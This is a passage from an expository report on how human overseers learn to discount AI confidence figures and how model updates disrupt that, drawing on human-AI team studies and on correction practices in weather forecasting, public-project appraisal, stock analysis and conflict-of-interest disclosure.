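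Participants judged updates better when they watched the old and new versions play side by side on a board where the versions' scores differed most. This especially helped them spot harmful updates, but choosing such a board requires knowing how both versions score. A deployer could prepare the comparison, while an overseer working alone would have to find informative cases by trial and error.

An overseer who has learned to discount an AI's stated confidence may stop doing so after an update, assuming that the update fixed the AI's overconfidence. Newer versions are not reliably better calibrated, so the discount may still be needed.

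### When a better AI makes the team worse

An update can make an AI more accurate and still lead to worse decisions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, using an assembly-line game. People played 150 rounds with an AI that was right 80% of the time until an update at round 75 raised its accuracy to 85%. When the update moved the AI's errors to kinds of object it had previously judged correctly, people did worse with the more accurate AI than with the old one.

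The payoffs from their other game show how this can happen. Players earn 4 cents for accepting a right judgement and lose 16 for accepting a wrong one. A player who knew exactly which 20 of every 100 objects the AI gets wrong, and rejected only those, would accept 80 right judgements and earn 320 cents per 100 rounds.

| AI after the update | Player's old habit | Earnings per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
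| Wrong on 15 of the same 20 objects | Accepts 80 right judgements and misses 5 newly right ones | 320 cents |
| Wrong on 15 objects it used to get right | Accepts 65 right judgements and 15 wrong ones | 20 cents |

The updated AI is right on 85 of 100 objects in both rows. In the second row, the player rejects 20 judgements that are now right and accepts the 15 that are wrong. The losses from those 15 cancel almost all the earnings from the other 65. A player who learned the new pattern would earn 340 cents, so the harm comes entirely from the outdated habit.

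Bansal and colleagues measure the risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

The update in the first row scores 100%, so it is compatible. The one in the second row scores 65/80, or 81%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would consider them equally good.

Developers can also train a model to be more compatible. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors to the quantity that training minimises:

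total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

At λ = 0, this is ordinary training. At λ = 3, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts as much as four other mistakes, so training introduces such a mistake only if doing so corrects more than four old ones. A larger λ protects users' habits but leaves more of the old errors in place. Bansal and colleagues present λ as a way for the developer to choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

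Updates also introduce new errors in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) tested updates within model families such as Llama and Phi and found new errors in many tasks, at worst in more than 60% of cases. Dialogue summarisation had especially many because even a small drop in the quality score counted as an error. New errors were more common when the update brought a smaller overall gain, so a minor update is not necessarily easier on users. The paper reduced new errors, while keeping most of the gain in accuracy, by training an extra component that makes the new version more compatible with the old one.

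Predicting which answers will become wrong is harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible predictors in open models, such as how much an answer's likelihood had changed between versions. On coding problems that the old version had solved, one predictor scored 0.80 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 but only 0.54 for a Mistral update, where 0.5 is chance. A deployer that wants to warn users about new errors will usually have to run both versions on the same tasks and compare the results.

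Even a compatible update can change the AI's confidence figures, so overseers who discount those figures would learn more from comparing how often the old and new versions are right at the same stated confidence. If answers stated at 90% confidence were right 70% of the time before the update and 88% afterwards, an overseer who still reads 90% as 70% will underestimate the AI's accuracy by 18 points.

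### Five confident mistakes and a slow recovery

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing an unannounced change in an AI's confidence. Its experiment resembles a temporary fault followed by a repair. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They then learned whether the AI had been right. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

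Dhuliawala and colleagues showed a control group 60 answers from an AI that was right 70% of the time and usually more confident when it was right. They showed another group ten such answers, then five wrong answers stated with 70% to 100% confidence, and then 45 more of the original kind. They call the original answers calibrated, although the AI's stated confidence averaged only about 57%, below its 70% accuracy.

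People who had seen the faulty answers bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. After the fault, they earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2, and the gap lasted through the 45 good answers. A third group saw five right answers given with very low confidence instead of the five confident mistakes. Their bets fell less, but they earned only 4.2 cents per question, so the underconfident answers reduced earnings almost as much as the confident mistakes did.

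In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number of confident mistakes. The table covers question 19 onwards, after the fault had ended for everyone.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
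| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

A single mistake had no clear effect on bets. After five or more mistakes, people's judgements improved in the last 20 questions, but their bets barely changed. In the group with nine mistakes, for example, correct judgements rose by 12 points, while the average bet rose by only 0.2 cents.

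Participants bet on their own judgement of the AI, and they could bet as much on the AI being wrong as on it being right. A low bet therefore shows that a person is less sure how to interpret the AI's confidence, which is not quite the same as discounting it. The table suggests that people relearned how to interpret the AI's confidence figures fairly well but remained unsure that they had.

Smaller bets caused an estimated three-quarters, roughly, of the loss in earnings after five mistakes, but only about a third after nine, with worse judgements causing the rest. This estimate assumes that participants bet as much on wrong judgements as on right ones, so their expected earnings per question are the bet multiplied by the difference between the shares of right and wrong judgements.

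Part of the caution was reasonable. The original AI was always right when it stated a confidence of 70% or more, and by the end of the session a participant would have seen about 14 such answers. Someone who had also seen five confident mistakes, and weighted every answer equally, would conclude that the AI's confident answers were right about 74% of the time. The true figure since the repair was 100%, but nobody had told participants about a repair, so they had no reason to discard the earlier evidence. An overseer would be in the same position if their AI developed a fault and was then repaired without their being told of either.

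Confident mistakes on one kind of question also lowered people's bets on another. In another version of the experiment, the AI made confident mistakes only on maths or only on trivia. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. An update that makes a model worse at one task can therefore make people rely on it less for tasks where its performance hasn't changed.

### Outdated markdowns and outdated trust

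The selective feedback described earlier should also make an outdated markdown last longer than outdated trust. Li and Steyvers's learning rule can be used to estimate the size of this effect after an update. For a fair comparison, the calculation uses a learning rate of 0.3 for baseline trust, whether trust is rising or falling. It includes only answers stated at 50% confidence, because these leave confidence sensitivity unchanged.

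If overseers see the outcome of every answer, a learned markdown would disappear slightly sooner after an update than learned trust. In one example, an overconfident AI becomes underconfident and typically states 50% confidence in its right answers. An overseer who learned to mark down the old version reads this as 13%. Nine such answers raise the overseer's baseline trust from −1.9 to zero, where they read 50% as 50% again. In the opposite example, an underconfident AI becomes overconfident and typically states 50% confidence in its wrong answers, which an overseer who learned to trust the old version reads as 92%. It takes about 12 such answers to lower baseline trust from 2.5 to zero.

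The result reverses if overseers see outcomes only for answers they accept. With a sharp cutoff, the overseer with the outdated trust accepts 96% of the wrong answers and so sees nearly all the evidence against the old rule. The overseer with the outdated markdown accepts only about one answer in 23, and learns little from each because these are the highest-confidence answers, which the overseer already expected to be mostly right under the old rule.

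This argument assumes that people discover the mistakes they accept but don't learn whether the answers they reject were right, and neither is always true. A programmer may accept code with a flaw that nobody finds for a year. A doctor who overrules an AI's warning may order a test that shows the warning was correct. Jones and colleagues' results without feedback suggest that outdated trust can also last when nobody sees outcomes at all.

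Dhuliawala and colleagues observed a slow recovery, which supports the conclusion that distrust lasts. But missing feedback can't explain why bets stayed low for 45 questions, because participants learned on every question whether the AI was right, whatever they had decided. Other possible causes include the record of confident mistakes, a stronger reaction to losses than to gains, and inertia. Biswas and colleagues found many unchanged ratings, which suggests that inertia is common even with full feedback, but inertia should preserve outdated trust as well as outdated distrust.

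A full test needs a comparison group that first learns to trust an AI too much and then has to unlearn it, which Dhuliawala and colleagues did not have. The nearest evidence comes from a chess study that Liu (2026) reanalysed in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. When the quality of the AI's advice dropped partway through the task, people's performance fell sharply and then partly recovered. They had begun to adapt to the worse AI within the ten trials recorded after the drop, while the bets in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment had not recovered after 45. The argument predicts a difference in this direction, but the two studies used different tasks and measures, and the chess study changed the quality of the advice, not its stated confidence.

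Becoming more sceptical in general is a poor defence against outdated trust. In a study of judgements about art that Liu also reanalysed, the people who performed best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. An overseer who trusts the AI less every time they suspect an update may replace one outdated rule with another that is harder to correct.

The harm from an outdated rule depends on which kind of mistake it causes as well as how long it lasts. With Bansal and colleagues' payoffs and the complete reversals in the opening calculation, outdated trust costs about 7.7 cents per answer, because half the answers are wrong, the overseer accepts 96% of those, and each one accepted costs 16 cents. An outdated markdown costs about 1.8 cents per answer in missed earnings, so it would have to last more than four times as long to do equal damage. In medicine, the outdated markdown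 could easily be the more harmful of the two, because dismissing one correct warning of a tumour can be far worse than following up several false ones.

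## What happened when other fields published correction factors

If someone else measured the new correction after an AI update, overseers would not have to work it out from their own mistakes. Weather services have supplied such corrections since 1972, and the UK Treasury has published them for public projects since 2003. Two other cases are useful comparisons, although nobody supplies a correction factor in them. Investors can work out a stock analyst's usual error from past forecasts, and people who hear about a professional adviser's conflict of interest have to guess how far to discount the advice.

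### Weather forecasts

Weather models simulate the atmosphere on a grid and make systematic errors at particular places. A model whose grid smooths out a mountain range, for example, may forecast too much rain for the town behind it. In 1972, Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry described a remedy called model output statistics (MOS). According to NOAA's *What is MOS?*, a page from the US agency that includes the National Weather Service, the method finds a statistical relationship between the weather and the model's forecasts of it. For temperature, the equation has this form:

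corrected temperature = a + b₁ × first model output + b₂ × second model output + …

The model outputs might be forecast temperature near the ground and forecast humidity higher up. Meteorologists fit a and the slopes to past forecasts and observations, so these numbers play the same role as b and w in a discount rule. Software applies the equations, and forecasters receive the corrected figure. The first MOS product to cover all of the contiguous United States predicted the probability of rain. It replaced a forecast that forecasters had made by judgement (Dallavalle, 2020).

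The equations are right only for the model that produced the past forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts a town's temperature 2 degrees too high on average, so the fitted equation subtracts 2 degrees. If developers then fix the error in the model, the equation still subtracts 2 degrees and makes accurate forecasts too cold. NOAA says MOS does not account for changes to the model, and advises that a changed model needs new equations and a new sample of forecasts.

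This happened in the United States in 2001, a year after the Weather Service introduced a new set of MOS equations. Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll describe in *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes* how the service ran an updated weather model alongside the old one for several test periods and applied the same equations to both. In the first test, for March, the MOS temperature forecasts were about 2 degrees Fahrenheit cooler with the updated model. This led the modellers to find and fix a mistake in how the model handled snow cover. In a second test, on February's weather, the update still changed the forecasts' bias from about 1 degree too warm to about half a degree too cool. In a third test, in April and May, the MOS temperature forecasts were less accurate with the updated model.

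The service released the update anyway because it removed false alarms about tropical storms, which mattered more than the temperature bias. This was reasonable, but it left people who relied on the temperature forecasts with equations made for the old model.

#### Refitting after a change

Refitting the equations takes time because the new version of the model has to produce enough forecasts first. Erickson and colleagues tested how the choice of past data affected the equations' accuracy on the updated model. Equations fitted only to data from 1999 and 2000, when the model's physics had been most uniform, did worst. Equations fitted to data from 1997 to 2000 did almost as well as the existing ones, whose data went back to 1992. A long record that mixed several versions of the model was therefore better than a short, uniform one.

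They also tested a stopgap that needs only the previous day's error:

corrected model temperature = today's forecast − (yesterday's forecast for today − today's actual value)

If yesterday's run forecast 60 degrees for today and the actual temperature is 63, the correction adds 3 degrees to today's forecasts for the coming days. Erickson and colleagues refitted the equations with model temperatures corrected this way, which removed about 1.5 degrees of the cool bias in forecasts of daily highs for most forecast ranges. A single day's error is partly chance, so the method adds some noise, but the forecasts stayed accurate and nearly unbiased from mid-May to the end of August.

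Canada's weather service stopped using model output statistics (MOS) for a decade because its models changed too often. In *Statistical Postprocessing of Operational NWP Output*, Wilson and Casati (2020) recall that the service introduced MOS forecasts in 1986 and found that the wind forecasts got worse with a new model. By 1989 it had replaced all its MOS forecasts with an older method, which relates local weather to the observed state of the atmosphere instead of to a model's forecasts. The older method's equations work with any model, but they don't correct any model's particular errors.

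The service then tuned the older wind equations to the 1989 model and kept them until 2000, although the model changed several times in between. Wilson and Casati think forecast quality must have fallen, but no forecaster complained. The forecasters, who received the corrected figures every day, apparently did not notice that the correction was out of date or did not think it worth reporting.

In 2000, the Canadian service brought back MOS in a form that updates itself. Software refits the equations about once a week. For temperature, it starts using data from a new model version after about 30 cases, gives the new cases extra weight, and drops the old version's data after about 300, so the equations gradually shift from correcting the old version's errors to correcting the new one's. But the system takes work to maintain, and in 2018 the service replaced its self-updating forecasts of rain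 and cloud with a simpler method that needs less upkeep but doesn't correct the model's bias.

One way to avoid the wait for new data is to stop changing the model. In 1990, National Weather Service staff worried about the cumulative effect of planned changes to a regional model on its MOS forecasts, because they had no plans to refit the equations. After one more set of changes in August 1991, the service froze that model so developers could build MOS equations for a fixed version.

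The other approach is to run one version of the model on past dates for which the weather is known. Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen, in *Reforecasts*, did this with a 1998 model for every day from 1979 onwards. To correct a new rain forecast, they found past dates when the model had made a similar forecast and used the rain that fell on those dates. For the winters of 2002 and 2003, the corrected forecasts beat the Weather Service's own, which came from a newer model with a finer grid. They did not correct the newer model's forecasts in the same way, so the result shows how much correction can improve a forecast, not that the older model was better.

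The amount of data mattered more for rare events. Using 24 years of past forecasts instead of three clearly helped for heavy rain, because three years contain few similar storms, but it hardly helped for light rain. The main drawback is the computing time, which weather services usually prefer to spend on finer grids. A later US dataset, *NOAA's Second-Generation Global Medium-Range Ensemble Reforecast Dataset*, used the model version then in operation, so its corrections applied to the forecasts people were receiving.

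### The UK Treasury's uplifts for public projects

Officials who plan public projects tend to underestimate what they will cost and how long they will take. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells them to add a percentage to their estimates to correct for this optimism bias. They should base the percentage on data from similar projects if they have it, and otherwise use the Treasury's figures. The ranges in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* are:

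| Type of project | Added to construction time | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1% to 4% | 2% to 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2% to 39% | 4% to 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1% to 20% | 3% to 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% to 25% | 6% to 66% |
| Equipment and development | 10% to 54% | 10% to 200% |

The upper figures show how far, on average, past estimates made at the outline business case stage fell short for traditionally procured government projects. A typical non-standard building estimated at £100 million therefore cost about £151 million, and a typical equipment or development project cost three times its estimate. The figures come from a 2002 review of 50 large public projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. Because the 50 projects were split across several categories, each average is based on only a few projects,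 and chance could have changed it substantially.

Appraisers start from the upper figure. They can reduce it if they show that the project team has dealt with known causes of overruns, such as an inadequate business case or a complex design. Each cause accounts for a share of the uplift. If the team for a non-standard building has fully dealt with causes that account for half the uplift, the addition to the building's cost falls from 51% to about 26%.

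A fixed percentage would penalise careful planners, because an average is too high for a well-prepared project and too low for a badly prepared one. This rule avoids that, but the reduction it allows depends on a judgement about how well the project has managed its risks. People who underestimate costs are also likely to overestimate how well they have managed risks. An appraiser who argued the uplift down to the lower figure would add only £4 million to the £100 million building.

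Planners could also adapt by submitting lower estimates. Suppose the building will really cost £151 million, and its planners want the official figure to stay at £100 million. If they know the Treasury will add 51%, they can submit £66 million. The official figure will still be about £100 million, and the project will overrun by as much as before.

It is unclear whether the uplifts have made estimates more accurate or whether planners have adapted in this way. Comparing final costs with adjusted budgets wouldn't settle it, because fewer projects would exceed the larger budgets even if estimates hadn't improved, and some managers might simply spend the extra money. A better test would compare planners' unadjusted estimates with final costs before and after 2003. If the estimates fell further below final costs once planners knew the uplift percentages, planners had probably started to allow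 for them.

The percentages may also be out of date. They still come from HM Treasury's *Optimism bias* (2003) and describe projects from the two decades before it. Construction methods, contracts and appraisal have changed since, but a planner who uses the default figures applies the old average.

### Stock analysts with predictable errors

Stock analysts forecast how much profit companies will report each quarter. Hilary and Hsu (2013) compare two invented analysts in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*. Analyst A's forecasts are always three cents per share too low. Analyst B's are two cents too high half the time and two cents too low the other half. B's forecasts are closer to the truth, but A's are more useful because an investor who knows A's habit can add three cents and get the exact figure.

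The standard way of splitting up squared errors shows why:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

A's average squared error is 9 + 0, and B's is 0 + 4. Adding a constant can remove the first term but not the second, so it reduces A's error to zero and leaves B's at 4.

Hilary and Hsu tested whether investors behave as if they know this. They used quarterly forecasts from 1994 to 2006, covering 38,096 analyst-company pairs. For each pair, they measured how strongly the company's share price moved over three days when the analyst revised a forecast. They then ranked the analysts covering each company by consistency (a small standard deviation of their errors) and by accuracy (a small average distance from the reported profit).

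Prices responded more to consistent analysts than to accurate ones, with coefficients of 8.71 for consistency and 1.97 for accuracy. An increase of one standard deviation in the consistency ranking was associated with a rise in the price response of about 47% of the median response, compared with about 11% for accuracy. The gap was smaller (0.72 versus 0.45) when Hilary and Hsu used a version of the measure that reduces the influence of extreme values. In both versions, all the factors together explained less than 2% of the variation in price responses, so an analyst's consistency is a poor guide to how prices will respond to that particular analyst.

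Hilary and Hsu looked at analysts' early careers to test whether consistent analysts simply have better sources inside companies. Prices did not respond more strongly to the first six quarters of forecasts from analysts who later proved consistent. If investors were responding to better sources, the stronger response should have appeared from the start, whereas investors can learn about a steady bias only from a track record. Consistency also mattered more where analysts' errors were large, which fits the idea that investors correct the biases they can see.

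The effect was much stronger for companies that institutions, such as pension funds, mostly owned.

| Institutional ownership of the company | Effect of consistency | Effect of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Above the median | 1.03 | 0.37 |

Hilary and Hsu conclude that professional investors can undo a steady bias, while many private investors take forecasts more or less at face value. The evidence is indirect because they compared companies with different owners, not the trades of different investors. But Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, found a similar pattern in forecasts by companies' own managers, where how consistent the errors were influenced investors and analysts more than accuracy did.

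Investors had good conditions for learning how far off an analyst's forecasts usually are. Companies report their profits every quarter, in the same units as the forecasts, so an investor can calculate the analyst's usual error from public records even if no one publishes that figure.

Analysts also had a reason to keep their bias steady. Many of them deliberately forecast slightly low, which lets a company's managers beat the forecast. Hilary and Hsu argue that managers give these analysts better information in return, which makes the analysts' errors more predictable. Analysts who forecast low more often were more consistent but less accurate. Consistent analysts were less likely to move to a smaller firm and more likely to appear in an annual list of the best analysts.

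### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, listeners learn that they have a reason to discount the advice, but not by how much. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports that people discount such advice too little, and that advisers exaggerate more after disclosing the conflict.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants were students, who acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed how much money was in six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Before each guess, an adviser suggested a value. The adviser had examined the jar closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate,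 while others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and only some of the latter's estimators knew about that incentive. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
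| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. In response, estimators departed from the advice by an average of $7.64, instead of $5.17, but this increase of about $2.50 did not make up for the $4 increase in the suggestions. Their errors grew significantly. Their earnings fell by about a fifth, a difference just short of statistical significance.

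The evidence that people discounted too little is less clear than the evidence that advisers exaggerated. When advisers disclosed their conflict, estimators' average guess was $18.14, almost exactly the true average. Cain points out that everyone tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes accidentally closer to the truth. The guesses were too high compared with what unconflicted advisers thought the jars were worth. Individual guesses were also far from the truth in both directions, and a better average discount would not have fixed that. Advisers who had disclosed a conflict varied more in how much they exaggerated, so an estimator could not know whether to subtract $2 or $12.

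A second experiment, with 261 people and real house prices, avoided the general underestimation and kept each estimator with the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest suggested about $236,000, and those who disclosed theirs suggested about $255,000. This time, estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, and the discount generally moved their estimates towards the actual price.

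In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examine two reasons why disclosure leads advisers to exaggerate. The strategic reason is that advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice exaggerate to compensate. The moral reason is that advisers feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. Hiding the size of the discount might reduce the strategic response, but it would not reduce the moral one.

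Even a clear warning about the direction of a bias may not help people correct for it. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer, some that it came from someone who wanted a low answer, and some that it was random. Their estimates shifted towards the figures they saw, and the warnings made no significant difference.

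Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a doctor with a conflict of interest may give biased advice in good faith. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar coin-jar experiment with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They found that mandatory disclosure could still make matters worse, though it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

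### What differs between the cases

The four fields differ in who makes the correction, how often anyone remeasures it, and whether the source of the biased figure can respond to the correction.

| Case | Who applies the correction | How often someone re-estimates it | Does the source react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | The weather service's software | After a model change, or weekly in Canada | The model doesn't, but its developers may change it |
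| Public projects | The project's appraisers | The 2003 figures are still the default | Planners could submit lower estimates |
| Analysts | Each investor | Investors can do it every quarter | Analysts keep a steady low bias |
| Disclosed conflicts | The listener, without a figure | Listeners had two or three rounds of feedback | Advisers exaggerate more |

Comparing whole fields can't show which of these differences matters most, because several change at once. Comparisons within a field are more informative. The US weather tests used the same equations and the same weather and changed only the model version, so the loss of accuracy came from using an old correction on a new model. In the coin experiment, researchers chose at random which advisers had to disclose, so disclosure caused the extra exaggeration. The evidence on who applies the correction is weaker, because companies with many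 institutional owners differ from others in more than their investors' skill.

A source that reacts can cancel a correction completely. Suppose an adviser wants a listener to end up $5 above the truth and expects the listener to subtract d dollars. The adviser will then say:

truth + 5 + d

The listener subtracts d and ends up with an estimate that is $5 too high, whatever the size of d. Measuring the bias more carefully doesn't help, because the adviser raises the figure again after each new measurement. A company that shrinks its planners' upward adjustments to sales forecasts by a published percentage could have the same problem.

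The reaction has limits when the listener can check the results. An analyst whose forecasts suddenly went from three cents too low to ten cents too low would look erratic, and investors would give the forecasts less weight. The jar advisers risked much less. Estimators rarely dealt with the same adviser twice in a row, and they learned the true values only in the last three rounds. They did no better in those rounds, but three results are too few to learn the habits of several advisers.

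Even a steady bias can change when the source's incentives change. In October 2000, US regulators required companies to release important information to all investors at the same time, so managers could no longer reward friendly analysts with private information. Hilary and Hsu found that analysts then underestimated earnings less often, and that their errors became larger and less consistent. An investor who kept adding the usual three cents would have been correcting for a bias the rule had weakened.

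## Should deployers publish correction factors?

Deployers should publish how often their systems are right at each level of stated confidence, with separate figures for each version and type of task. A single correction, such as "read 90% as 70%", would often be wrong for the user's work, and it would mislead people who have already learned to discount the AI. If a product shows its confidence as a number, it is usually better to correct the number before showing it, as weather services do.

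The argument for publishing a correction factor needs five premises:

1. The AI's over- or underconfidence is systematic, so past answers are a guide to future ones.
2. The deployer can measure the bias better than users can.
3. The measured bias also holds for the user's own tasks.
4. Users will apply the factor properly.
5. Publishing a factor works better than correcting the AI's output.

### Is the bias systematic?

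The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by nine points on average. They also tended to reuse a few round figures. When they estimated ages at death, 91% of the non-reasoning models' confidence figures and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of 5%. A correction table with eleven rows, from 50% to 100%, would therefore cover many of the confidence figures an overseer sees.

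However, the same models were overconfident on logic puzzles and underconfident on reading comprehension, so no single correction factor would have suited both tasks. In *A black box procedure for LLM confidence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, an engineering manager who wants to use language models in critical applications calls current models "inconsistently overconfident".

A bias that differs between tasks is still systematic if it stays the same within each task. If a model is 25 points overconfident on every batch of logic puzzles and 12 points underconfident on every batch of reading questions, a separate correction factor for each task will work. If the gap on logic puzzles alone swung between those values from batch to batch, no factor would help. A deployer can check whether a bias is stable by repeating its test on fresh questions of the same type. Hsiao's results for AI judges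 changed little when part of the test was repeated on fresh examples, which suggests that biases can be fairly stable within a task.

### Can deployers measure it better than users?

A deployer can test a new version on thousands of questions before release. An overseer needs about 84 outcomes to detect a 10-point bias, and may never learn whether the answers they rejected were right.

Independent evaluators can also measure calibration, because it doesn't require access to a model's internals. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested both models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Both had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors, so a correction factor measured on the older models would have been out of date. Independent measurement would also help users who suspect a deployer of choosing a flattering test.

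The main difficulty is the number of answers someone has to grade. To estimate a true rate p to within a given margin, with 95% confidence, the number is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

If answers stated at 90% confidence are right about 70% of the time, estimating that rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 900 graded answers (3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0009). The deployer needs that many for each combination of confidence level, task type and model version. The right-hand column below assumes five confidence levels and six task types, with a true rate near 70% in each of the 30 combinations.

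| Margin of error | Graded answers for one combination | Graded answers for one version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 | about 2,400 |
| 5 points | 323 | about 9,700 |
| 3 points | 897 | about 27,000 |
| 1 point | 8,068 | about 242,000 |

Some confidence levels are also rare. If only 3% of a model's answers come with 70% confidence, the deployer has to collect 30,000 answers to get 900 at that level.

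Deployers have to grade a new set of answers for each version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Measuring all three versions to within 3 points would have taken about 81,000 graded answers in five months.

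Most decisions require fewer answers than this, because they don't need a margin of error as small as 3 points. An overseer who accepts any answer that is more likely right than wrong only needs to know that the true accuracy is between 60% and 80%, which takes 81 answers. If the calibration curve is close to a straight line in log-odds, a deployer can also fit one line to all the confidence levels together, which takes far fewer answers than estimating each level separately.

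Software can grade questions that have one fixed answer, so most of the cost is paying experts to grade the rest. At five minutes per answer, grading 27,000 answers would take an expert about 2,250 hours. Deployers could therefore publish precise figures for arithmetic or factual questions at fairly low cost, but only rough ones for legal drafting or medical advice, where users may need them more.

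### Does it hold for the user's tasks?

A deployer that samples real requests and reports each type of work separately can give many users a relevant correction factor. But a factor that is correct for one version and one type of task may still be wrong at a particular workplace. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that two copies of what seems to be the same system can behave differently at different sites, because the sites differ in their local data, update schedule or installation. So a hospital can't assume that a factor measured at another hospital applies to its own patients.

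Users who do several kinds of work can at least choose the row of a correction table that matches each task. A manager who wants to know how many of the 90%-confidence answers a team gets will be wrong needs an average weighted by the team's mix of tasks.

The weights have to be each subject's share of the answers stated at 90%, which may differ from its share of the team's overall workload. If the AI is usually less sure about law, legal questions could make up three-quarters of the week's questions but only half of the 90% answers. If 80% of the coding answers and 60% of the legal answers stated at 90% are right, the correct average is then 70%, rather than the 65% that weighting by workload would give.

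An organisation whose work doesn't match any published row can measure its own correction factors. At the 10-point margin, it would need to grade about 80 past answers at each confidence level it cares about.

### Would users apply it properly?

The most relevant evidence is the second experiment by Li and colleagues, which had disappointing results. Another 126 people did the same city-photo task with an underconfident, well-calibrated or overconfident AI, but this time everyone first read a notice describing the AI's calibration. They got feedback after each of the ten practice photos and then saw an overall accuracy score. They got no feedback on the 30 photos that followed.

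The table compares these participants with those in the first experiment, who received neither the notice nor the feedback.

| | Overconfident AI, no help | Overconfident AI, notice and feedback | Underconfident AI, no help | Underconfident AI, notice and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the bias | 26% | 74% | 29% | 76% |
| Trust in the AI's predictions | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Advice adopted | 70% | 46% | 40% | 45% |
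| Overreliance | 41% | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Underreliance | 73% | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from using the AI | 7.2 points | 8.0 points | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |

Most people now recognised the bias, but their decisions hardly improved. With the overconfident AI, they accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. With the underconfident AI, none of the changes in behaviour was statistically significant.

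The 0.8-point improvement with the overconfident AI could easily be due to chance. With 42 people in each group, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 4.0. A useful benefit is possible, but the notice and feedback probably didn't recover the full 4.7 points lost to overconfidence in the first experiment. A comparison within the second experiment is stronger evidence, because Li and colleagues assigned its participants to the three AIs at random. Those with the well-calibrated AI gained 12.5 points, 4.5 more than those with the overconfident AI, so overconfidence still reduced the gain after people had been warned about it.

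The fall in trust is especially strange for the underconfident AI, because the notice about it gave the example of an AI that states 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, which is a reason to trust its answers more. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by social rules, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

Feedback alone probably didn't cause the drop. People with the well-calibrated AI received the same kind of feedback, and their trust in its predictions hardly changed (5.0 versus 5.2 in the first experiment). Ten photos are also too few to reveal a 10-point bias. The notice is therefore the more likely cause, but everyone received both the notice and feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

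#### Why this was not a test of a correction factor

Li and colleagues told people the direction of the bias but gave them no number to apply. The notice about the overconfident AI included figures only in an example, in which an AI claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap was twice the overconfident AI's actual gap.

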